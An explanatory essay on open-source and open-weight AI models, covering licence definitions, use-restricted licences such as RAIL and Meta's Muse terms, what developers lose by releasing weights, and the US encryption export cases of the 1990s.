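# Open-source freedom and government control of dangerous AI models

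## What makes software or an AI model open?

Open-source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. The best-known example is the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Open-Access AI* (2024). Some AI developers release their models in a similar way, as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Supporters see this as the same freedom that made Linux possible. Critics answer that a model able to help a microbiologist or a network engineer can also help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and that nobody can recall a file once others have copies. The US, EU and Chinese governments have each had to decide how to treat such releases. What they could restrict depends on what a developer has published, and the word "open" covers several different arrangements.

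### Source code, programs and licences

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into a file of instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Someone who has only the compiled file can use the software, but they need the source code to find out how it works or to repair it. They also need the author's permission, usually given in a licence, because copyright law reserves the right to copy and change software to its author. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow practically any use, including sale, as long as the copyright notice stays in place. Other licences attach more conditions.

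The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the meaning of "open source" for nearly three decades, checks licences against the conditions in its Open Source Definition. The two conditions that matter most for AI are that the source code must come in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and that the licence may not discriminate between users or purposes. Outsiders who have the source code can develop their own version of a project, called a fork. Apple built Darwin, the core of macOS and iOS, from the code of two open projects, and Nobel and colleagues stress that it could do so because it had the source code, not just the compiled programs.

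### What an AI model consists of

Mistral Large 4 is a model that the French company Mistral published in October 2026. It answers questions, writes code and interprets images. The model is a very long calculation, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, puts their number at about a trillion, of which some 49 billion are used to produce each token, a word or piece of a word.

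Developers set these numbers through training, not by hand. The developer collects training data, which for a language model is mostly text, and runs it through the calculation with a program called the training code. When the output differs from the data, the code adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres for this training. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so lawmakers use training compute as a rough measure of capability.

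People can run finished weights but can hardly read them, as with a compiled program, though weights are easy to change. In fine-tuning, someone continues the training on a small set of new examples to change the model's behaviour, at a small part of the original cost. Nobel and colleagues give the example of an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes like him. Developers also keep training their own models after first showing them. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing the weights, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

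Some changes, such as rebuilding a model on a different design or retraining it without part of the data, go beyond fine-tuning and require the training data and code. Training compresses the data and loses information, so nobody can reconstruct the data from the weights. Nobel and colleagues conclude that no engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, into Llama 3. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, weakens that conclusion somewhat because it can transfer abilities to a model of a different design without the original's weights or training data.

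### Degrees of release

Mistral released Mistral Large 4 at two degrees of openness in one month. From 6 October, customers could send the model requests over the internet and get answers, while the weights stayed on Mistral's machines. On 29 October, Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Meta's Muse family includes models at three degrees of openness, covering all but the fullest.

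| Degree of release | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service only (a closed model) | Answers from the developer's or a host's computers | Muse Wonder (Meta, October 2026) |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | The weights, with limits on uses or users | Muse Spark Open (Meta, October 2026); Mistral Large 4 |
| Weights under a permissive licence | The weights, for practically any use | Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) |
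| Weights with data and code | What a skilled team needs to train the model again | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

Meta keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for the company on AI, cited security and performance as its reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

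Anyone can download Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, under a licence that Meta wrote for it. Lambert (2026) describes the terms in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products that contain the model must display the words "Built with Muse", users must accept an acceptable use policy, and larger companies need a separate agreement with Meta. The conditions also cover the model's outputs and models that others derive from it. Lambert gives the size threshold as $20 million in revenue a month, while Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives it as $20 million over twelve months and applies the requirement to companies that sell access to the model. Internal research and internal applications are free.

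Most of these limits protect revenue. Cornelißen explains that Mistral's licence, adapted from the MIT text, restricts users only if they sell hosting of the model. Two years earlier, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Only the acceptable-use policy is meant to prevent harm, and it conflicts most with the open-source tradition, where objections to use-restricted licences go back decades. A restrictive licence is therefore not evidence that a developer considers its model dangerous.

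Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, carries the standard Apache 2.0 licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its large models under permissive MIT-type terms, so any cloud company may host them and charge for access without a revenue ceiling. Buyers still have to read each licence. *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), a law-firm note on the Legal 500 site, warns that rights can change from one release of a model to the next and that no single definition of an "open" model is generally accepted.

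Most models released with their weights, data and code are research models. While the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was drafting its definition of open-source AI, volunteers checked existing models against it. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists those that passed: OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because components were missing or the legal terms conflicted with open-source principles. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. The OSI calls these results a learning exercise, not a certification. They date from 2024, and the models tested are far weaker than those of late 2026.

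### The Open Source AI Definition

People in software had long agreed that source code is the preferred form for changing a program, but there was no settled equivalent for an AI model. The Open Source Initiative offered one in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, published on 28 October 2024 after two years of work. The definition adopts the free software movement's four freedoms (to use, study, modify and share, for any purpose) and lists what a person needs to exercise them.

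Under the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition, a developer who wants to call a model open source has to publish its parameters and the complete code for training and running it, including the code that processed and filtered the data. The developer must also provide "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes a full description of all the data, even data that can't be shared, covering where it came from, how the developer selected it, who labelled it and how, and what the filters removed. The developer must also list the public data and the data available from third parties, whether free or paid, and say how to get each. The definition sets no safety conditions. The OSI treats responsible development, and any government regulation of it, as a separate discussion.

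The Open Source Initiative's FAQ goes a little further than the text of the definition, sorting training data into four classes by legal status. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say where to find public data, which others can inspect only while it stays online, and data that others can obtain from its owners. They must describe data that nobody may share, such as patient records, in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

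The OSI's reasons for asking no more than this are partly legal. Many laws that permit training on a work do not permit redistributing it. All Things Open cites the example of the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, which let developers train on copyrighted material but not redistribute it. Privacy law protects medical records, and what counts as public domain varies by country. On this view, requiring all data to be public would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while closed developers kept training on everything they could lawfully read. The OSI also cites its volunteer groups' finding that people who modify a model rely more on the code for training and data processing than on the original data.

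Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reports that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineers endorsed the definition. Objectors included companies such as Meta that publish weights but don't disclose their data, and which stood to lose the label "open source". Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, complained in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that a "one size fits all" test ignores the spectrum between closed and open.

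The Free Software Foundation, from the older and stricter wing of the movement, finds the definition too lax. Its position, quoted by FOSS Force, is that a machine-learning application cannot be called free unless all its training data is free. In slides for the developers' conference FOSDEM in February 2025, the foundation said that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch, not merely add to its training. It repeated the demand in March 2026, after finding one of its own books in Anthropic's training data, and said the company should "share complete training inputs with every user", as quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. A 2025 proposal to the developers of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, also set a stricter test for training data than the OSI's.

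In its slides, the foundation accepts the OSI's starting premise that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code. The two camps disagree about which modifications count. Someone who adapts a finished model to a new task doesn't need the original data. For someone who wants to know why a model has a particular bias, or to retrain it without a certain source, a description of the data is of limited help. Nobel and colleagues mention that some models overuse the word "delve", which may stem from Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders without the data can only guess. The critics therefore have the better argument about the freedom to study. The data matters less than they suggest for the freedom to modify a very large model, because few people who had it could pay to repeat the training.

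Version 1.0 was still the OSI's current text in August 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records a white paper and a conference on data governance, but no revision. The closest thing to a revision came on 29 May 2026, when the digital ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, approved a non-binding vocabulary for AI openness that OSI staff had helped to draft. In it, "Open Source AI" must come with its full training data unless sharing the data is legally or technically impossible, in which case data information is enough. The Open Source Initiative (2026) notes that this narrows the exceptions its own definition allows. A further label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", allows no exceptions.

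The ministers also reserve "Open Weights" for models under an open-source licence and call the rest "Weights Available". Muse Spark Open is not an open-weight model by that definition, but it is in common usage, where the term covers any model whose weights the public can download, regardless of its licence.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

While a model runs only as a service, every request passes through computers that its developer, or a host under contract, controls. Anthropic could therefore discover that people were using its model Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, ban and report the accounts, and adjust its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts. Publishing the weights takes four abilities away from the developer:

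- It no longer sees what people do with the model, because they can run it on their own machines.
- It cannot cut off a user, who needs no account and no connection to the developer.
- It cannot update every copy. A corrected version is a new file, and those who hold the old one may ignore it.
- It cannot withdraw the model. It can delete its own page on Hugging Face, but the copies that others have made will keep working, and their holders can pass them on.

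A licence restores none of these abilities. It gives the developer grounds to sue, which helps somewhat against a large company but very little against an anonymous user. Lambert expects many people to ignore the Muse Spark Open licence and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. No court has yet ruled on the licence's terms.

Models of this size need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosts, which are companies that run the published weights for paying customers. A host can monitor requests and close accounts much as a closed developer can. But customers it turns away can go to another host or buy the hardware to run the model themselves. Financial Express reports that Muse Spark Open runs on a pair of Apple's high-end desktop computers.

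## Why do open-source communities refuse to restrict use?

Long before anyone could download an AI model, programmers who share their code decided that a program's author should not tell other people what to do with it. That rule now determines which licences count as free or open source. A model with an acceptable-use policy, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, does not qualify, however generous its other terms are.

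### The rule in three texts

The programmer Richard Stallman began campaigning for free software in 1983, and a year later he started GNU, a project to write an operating system that its users could control. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it.
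- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on your modified versions.

The numbering starts at zero because the list had only three freedoms around 1990. The freedom to run the program was added later and placed first because it was considered more basic than the others.

Freedom 0 applies to any person or organisation, and users don't have to tell the developer what they are doing with the program. If you give a program to others, under the definition "you are not entitled to impose your purposes on them". The freedom doesn't exempt anyone from the law, so using a free program to commit fraud is still illegal. It also doesn't oblige developers to make a program useful for everything. A program that rejects certain inputs can still be free, as long as users may remove the part that rejects them. By the same reasoning, a developer could train a model to refuse questions about nerve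 agents without violating freedom 0, but could not forbid users from training it to answer them.

Debian's developers adopted its Free Software Guidelines (Debian, 1997) after a month of discussion by email. Point 5 bars licences that discriminate against any person or group. Point 6 bars licences that restrict use in a "specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. Bruce Perens, who had drafted the guidelines as Debian's leader, later removed the references to Debian to create the Open Source Definition. Its criteria 5 and 6 repeat the two points almost word for word.

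All three texts set rules for people who write licences and don't address what a government may do. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lets licensors remind users of export restrictions but not make compliance a condition of the licence. The GNU Project takes the same position, so that one country's restrictions don't apply to users elsewhere. A law against distributing a dangerous program might conflict with the movement's wider aims, but it wouldn't contradict the rule on licences.

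### Two justifications

The free software and open-source camps accept almost the same licences for different reasons. Stallman writes in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that the free software movement believes developers have an ethical duty to give users these freedoms. In its view, whoever controls a program has power over the people who depend on it, and a proprietary program is wrong even if it works well. The people who began to campaign for "open source" in 1998 wanted to persuade businesses, and argued that shared code becomes more powerful and reliable.

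The Open Source Initiative gives practical reasons for its two criteria against discrimination. Licences may not discriminate against people because it wants the widest range of people to contribute. They may not discriminate against fields of endeavour, mainly because it wants to stop licences that shut out commercial users. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) similarly attributes the popularity of open licences to developers giving up control of their code, which anyone can then reuse and sell.

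These practical reasons apply only weakly to a licence that forbids one use hardly any contributor wants, such as designing a pathogen. An open project would lose nothing by excluding those users. Someone who holds the practical view could therefore accept a narrow exception if it did more good than harm. Stallman could not, because he denies that developers have the right to make exceptions. Yet the Open Source Initiative has been as strict as Stallman's Free Software Foundation, more out of worry that one exception would lead to others than for its official reasons.

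*The Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999) gives an example of a use restriction that outlasted its purpose. The University of California at Berkeley released a program for designing electronics under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Perens calls the ban laudable under apartheid but senseless afterwards, when people who had built on the program still had to pass it on. He also insists that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group must be equally free to use the same software, and writes, "These political arguments belong on the floor of Congress, not in software licenses."

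### Licences that break the rule

Some developers have restricted use anyway. Douglas Crockford, who popularised the data format JSON, published his code under the MIT licence with one sentence added: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The Free Software Foundation classes the licence as nonfree because that sentence restricts use, although it acknowledges that the restriction may be unenforceable. The licence does not define "evil", so it is most likely to trouble companies whose lawyers read licences closely.

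Coraline Ada Ehmke tried to be more specific in the Hippocratic License of 2019, which ties permission to human-rights standards. She also founded the Ethical Source movement, which aims to give developers a say in whether their work serves human rights. The Open Source Initiative replied that the Hippocratic License was not an open-source licence and asked for wording that did not imply it was one.

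The idea has spread much further in AI. In 2018, researchers proposed Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which let developers publish a model or its code while forbidding listed uses, such as harassment or spreading malware. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. The models included BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and Llama 2. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, has said that it prefers very open models whose licences rule out unethical use.

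McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, then examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences and 12.1%, or nearly 80,000, carried use restrictions. The number of restricted models was roughly twice the 2023 figure, but their share seems to have fallen, since the earlier study had put it above 20%. The two counts may not be fully comparable. DeepSeek, for one, applied use restrictions to its V2 and V3 models but now releases its large models under permissive licences.

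Meta's Llama models brought the dispute to a wide audience because Meta called them open source. The Open Source Initiative objected in 2023 that the Llama 2 licence restricted some commercial users and that its acceptable-use policy restricted use for certain purposes. The Free Software Foundation found the Llama 3.1 licence nonfree in 2025. According to McDuff and colleagues, who favour use restrictions, the spread of these licences is partly why the Open Source Initiative set out to define open-source AI.

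### Users' control over their own tools

Most of the case against such licences appears in one short essay, Stallman's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012). Stallman asks readers to imagine a shop that sells pens with conditions on what the buyer may write. Some buyers will write terrible things, including orders to torture a dissident. Stallman still thinks that a pen maker must not have the power to control what people do with their pens, and he applies the same view to text editors and compilers.

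The comparison is convincing when the tool contributes little to the harm, since an official without a pen can give the order by telephone. It is less convincing when the tool supplies most of the ability to do harm and the people who suffer are not its users. Deepfake software, which puts one person's face on another's body in a video, is an example. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, cite a 2019 study which found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women. An argument based on users' control over their own computing leaves out the harm to those women.

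Stallman would answer that the criminal law should protect third parties. He supports laws against fraud and does not want to shield anyone who commits it with free software. His answer is reasonable, but it limits what the argument from autonomy can prove. The autonomy argument counts against developers who set themselves up as masters over their users. Whether a state may restrict a tool to protect third parties is a separate question, which depends on how much harm the tool adds.

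### Whether a copyright holder should make rules of conduct

Free software licences are based on copyright. Stallman thinks using copyright to control what people do with a program stretches the law dangerously, and asks whether readers would like books to come with conditions on how they may use the information inside. The GNU Project notes that licences based on contract can impose a much larger range of restrictions, so the law does not entirely rule out restricting use.

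The deeper objection is that software authors disagree about what is wrong. The animal-rights group PETA proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to vertebrates, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He is also not a pacifist, and has helped persuade armies to adopt free software because they can check it for back doors. If every author could put personal convictions into a licence, users would have to follow rules set by thousands of people whom nobody chose.

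Use restrictions can also become outdated. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that developers define the forbidden uses at release, often in ambiguous terms, but new uses appear later and opinions about them change. This happened to the South African police clause.

Ethical Source supporters reply that developers are entitled to decide what their work is used for, as companies with closed products routinely do. After its employees protested, Google chose not to renew a contract to supply the US military with AI that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Few people thought Google was usurping the role of Congress by turning down a customer. On this view, volunteers who release their work under an open licence give up a choice that commercial suppliers keep.

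The analogy with Google holds only partly. Google declined to keep working for one customer, whereas a use-restricted licence binds strangers and everyone who receives the program from them. The objection to rules made by private parties is therefore strong, particularly for contested uses such as military work. But it does not apply to rules made by government. If political arguments belong in Congress, as Perens holds, then Congress may decide them, and opponents of a law on AI models need another reason to reject it.

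### Restrictions that pile up

Programmers usually build software from components written by many people, and the restrictions on each component apply to the combined program. Suppose someone builds a planning tool from a mapping component whose licence forbids military use, a statistics component whose licence forbids use in animal experiments, and a language model whose licence forbids commercial use. Anyone who uses the tool has to obey all three licences.

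| Intended use | Mapping component | Statistics component | Language model | Whole tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city studies road accidents | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A firm sells delivery routes | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A university tests a vaccine on mice | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An army plans supply routes | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

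Each licence alone would allow three of these four users, but together they allow only the city. Stallman points out that real programs use hundreds of components, so users would have to check hundreds of licences before starting a new task. He imagines one program banned only for pigs, another only for cows, and another for every vegetable except spinach.

Adding code under the GNU General Public License (GPL) can make the combined program impossible to distribute legally. The GPL is a copyleft licence, which means people who pass the program on may not add restrictions that take away the four freedoms. If the planning tool and a GPL component formed a single work, its author could not comply with the GPL and the three restrictive licences at once.

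The argument is stronger the more the licences differ in what they forbid. If all three forbade only the design of biological weapons, the planning tool would be as useful as its parts. AI licences do overlap a good deal. McDuff and colleagues found similar bans on harassment in the licences or policies for BLOOM, Llama and Google's Gemma models. But the wording varies. BLOOM's licence forbids people to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Google's policy extends to content that may harm individuals or groups, a much wider category. Someone who combined the two models would have to comply with both.

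A short shared list would remove most of this difficulty, and the engineering association IEEE has published a standard that could help. Developers have so far wanted to choose for themselves. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that generated RAIL licences from ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Its users created 308 licences in 14 months and selected quite different combinations of the optional clauses. Clauses about activities that risk death or injury were the least popular, although such harms dominate the debate about dangerous models. McDuff and colleagues suspect that users found it hard to imagine a text model causing death or injury.

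Stallman expected that accumulated restrictions would drive users to proprietary software. Instead, people often seem to combine the components and disregard the terms. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) looked for software built around language models that carries a more permissive licence than the components it depends on. It found 35,726 such conflicts, 52% of the cases it examined.

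### Licences and wrongdoers

Stallman's remaining argument is that use restrictions fail against the users it is most important to stop. He compares controlling users through licences to pushing an object with a long piece of cooked spaghetti. A developer whose licence forbids torture has to enforce the ban in the state's own courts. When victims of torture by the United States sued its government, judges dismissed the cases on national security grounds, and Stallman expects that a developer's suit over a licence would end the same way.

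Licence restrictions often disappear before they reach the user. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced 6,999 models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. Where the model had a licence written for machine learning, which usually restricts use, only 0.4% of the applications had a licence of that type. The other applications didn't necessarily break the rules, because developers can often license their own code permissively if they include the model's original terms.

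People who modify models also fail to pass on the licence terms. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) covers 908,449 models that derive from others or have descendants of their own, and finds that 13.2% omit restrictive terms they should have inherited. A descendant of Llama 3, for example, may appear under the Apache 2.0 licence, so someone who downloads it in good faith may not know that Meta forbade some uses. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) concludes that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises owners to add contracts or control who can download the files.

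These audits only compare licences. No one can currently measure how often people use models for forbidden purposes. A program that scans an application's code can detect a restricted model, but it can't detect what the application's users do with it. McDuff and colleagues support RAIL, but they describe the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". They suggest hidden marks in a model's output as one partial remedy.

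Stallman is probably right that a licence won't stop hostile states or anonymous criminals, though it has some hold on large companies. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about piled-up restrictions, since a clause that everybody ignored wouldn't hinder anyone. The two are consistent only if law-abiding users obey the restrictions and wrongdoers don't. In that case, a use restriction burdens honest users while preventing little of the worst harm, which is a more precise objection than the claim that licences don't work.

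Both sides also leave open the option of limiting what the software can do. Stallman accepts that developers influence how people use a program by choosing which functions to write, and that they need not add features suited to uses they dislike. McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers, unable to enforce their licences, will deliberately weaken a model's performance in certain domains. Whether such a weakness survives once others can fine-tune the weights is a technical rather than legal question.

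### What developers believe

The most detailed evidence on developers' attitudes comes from Widder and colleagues' interviews with participants in one open-source project for making deepfakes. They chose the project because it was an extreme case and because its leaders had publicly opposed unethical uses. Eleven people, including programmers, moderators and users, answered a recruitment message on the project's chat server. All were men, most were from the United States and Europe, and their median programming experience was seven years. Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small group to open source as a whole.

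The participants treated freedom 0 as something they could not change. "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that," one leader said of the software, although he had helped choose the licence that gave up control. By the time of the interviews, changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors, because the project used the GPL. A moderator thought that abandoning open source would "kill the project" by driving away its unpaid contributors. GitHub's guide to choosing a licence reinforces the norm by offering only licences that protect freedom 0.

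Leaders had considered adding a filter against pornography but decided it was pointless because anyone could delete it from the code. They feared that users would then gather around an unfiltered copy with no moderators. One participant disagreed. He said that most people who want to make pornographic videos have little interest in how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it. This is a better argument than the leaders allowed, because a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping everyone.

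Others compared the project to paint or Photoshop and placed all the responsibility on the user. Several said deepfakes would spread whatever they did, and some argued that wider use would teach the public to distrust video. Ehmke sorts the justifications in the study into four types, which she calls Freedom Zero, Open, Tech is Just a Hammer, and Inevitability, and asks whether they are "comforting fictions". The inevitability argument at least makes a factual claim that others can check, which is that one project's withdrawal changes little if equally good software is available elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for a project that is clearly ahead of the alternatives.

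The participants did not think freedom 0 obliged them to help everyone. Moderators refused technical support to people making pornographic deepfakes and banned those who asked for it. This was consistent with freedom 0, because the licence gives users a right to the code but not to anyone's time. However, one leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and overlooked them because the reports helped him improve the software.

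Later evidence is more limited. *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (2024) classified posts about two cases in which developers had altered their own widely used programs as a protest. Moral considerations appeared in 19% of the posts, the philosophy of open source in 15% and legal points in 8%, while 58% did not discuss rights or ethics. The posts show what people chose to write about after a program they relied on had changed, so they are a poor guide to what those people would think of a licence that forbade weapons research.

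Outside pressure visibly affected the deepfake project. Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and the chat service Discord had banned some of its members. The leaders published their statement on ethical use partly in response, and they adopted a code of conduct because GitHub made this a condition of lifting the login requirement. The companies didn't need a clause in the software's licence to take these steps.

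## What did the fight over encryption establish?

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to post encryption software online, and programmers challenged the requirement in court. The courts stopped well short of establishing a constitutional right to publish code, though people who oppose limits on open-weight models often cite the outcome as proof of one. The government relaxed its rules while the main case was still on appeal, and the appeals ruling against the rules no longer has legal force.

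### PGP and the printed book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a State Department licence. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies.

In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that brought strong encryption to personal computers. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for several years but closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had broken the law.

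MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, printed so that a scanner could read it. A buyer abroad could scan the pages and compile the program. Under rules issued in 1996, printed source code still needed no licence, while the same text on a floppy disk did, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the best-known ruling on the controls. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could easily scan.

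### Bernstein's case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, a program of fewer than four printed pages, and instructions in English. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for all three, though it later exempted the paper. Bernstein designed Snuffle partly as a political argument against the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction between the two was absurd and wanted to show that a hash function could serve as the core of an encryption system.

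He sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. She then found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning they made people get official permission before speaking. President Clinton had just moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In August 1997, Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too, but she suspended her order while the government appealed.

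In May 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that source code can't run until someone compiles it, and that text that would otherwise be protected doesn't lose that protection because it has a practical function.

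She left open the possibility that the government could license the publication of code. A licensing scheme for speech may be lawful if officials must decide within a short fixed time and applicants can quickly challenge a refusal in court. The encryption rules had neither safeguard. Officials had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline once they referred an application to the President, and no court could review the final decision. Officials could also refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The Supreme Court has also suggested that a prior restraint might stand if publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, but the government didn't claim that publishing Snuffle would do so.

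Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. She took no position on object code, the compiled form that computers run, although Patel had treated it as speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded encryption source code as a tool for building a machine, since most people who obtain it want to use it rather than read it. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in the dissent.

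The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed its rules again before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel in April 2000. According to Information Security News, Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail the case.

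Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer said officials did not want researchers at conferences to email them about every change to an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she dismissed it for lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein could not show an injury the court could remedy. Patel never decided whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quotes her as saying that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

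### Junger's case

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him that export licensing rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence to send the same chapter electronically. Showing software to a foreigner inside the United States also counted as an export, and the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* recounts his worry that he might have to keep foreign students out of his class.

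A trial judge ruled against Peter Junger in 1998 on the grounds that encryption code mainly performs a function. On 4 April 2000, three Sixth Circuit appeals judges unanimously reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000). They held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But they didn't strike down the export rules. They acknowledged that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech, and told the trial court to reconsider Junger's claims under the newly amended rules.

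Unlike the Bernstein opinion, this one is still good law. It binds federal courts only in the Sixth Circuit's four states (Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee), and it concerns source code that people can read.

### How publishing takes software out of the export rules

Programmers won more from the Commerce Department than from the courts. In January 2000, the department largely freed encryption source code from export controls if people could use the code commercially without agreeing to pay a licence fee or royalty. The change was partly meant to take account of the "open source" approach to software development (Federal Register, 2000). In October, a second notice extended the exemption to free compiled programs made from such code (Federal Register, 2000). In 2011, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security went further and let anyone post mass-market encryption programs for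 free and anonymous download without violating the Export Administration Regulations (BIS, 2011).

These changes brought encryption closer to the general rule for other software and information, known as the publication exclusion. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, tells its staff that unclassified software or technology is "published", and so outside the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. How dangerous the material is doesn't normally matter. Someone may therefore need a licence to send a controlled file privately to one colleague abroad, but not to post the same file publicly online.

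Encryption still has conditions of its own:

- Source code that uses standard cryptography is outside the EAR as soon as it is publicly available.
- Source code that uses non-standard cryptography is outside the EAR if it is publicly available and its publisher has emailed a notice to the government.
- A free compiled program is outside the EAR if its source code meets these conditions. Mass-market programs have a separate route.

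The Linux Foundation gives developers the same test for source code. The notice requirement used to cover standard cryptography also, and BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still mentions it for all public source code. But a law firm's note, *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, reports that BIS has dropped it for most code.

The exclusion is a regulation, so the Commerce Department can narrow it without a court's approval. For years the department did not fully extend it to encryption, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still controls some files for producing guns after they are published. The exclusion also generally covers model weights that anyone may download and share, unless the department writes an exception for them.

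### How developers came to believe that code is speech

Bernstein challenged export controls on free speech grounds but never questioned copyright in software. Developers soon did, as Reason's *Code Is Speech* (2013) recounts. In October 1999, a 16-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, helped release DeCSS, a short program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. After film studios sued people in the United States for distributing it, programmers republished its method in other forms, including a long poem in haiku. In 2001, US authorities arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov, who had worked on software that removed the protection from e-books. His arrest led to street protests.

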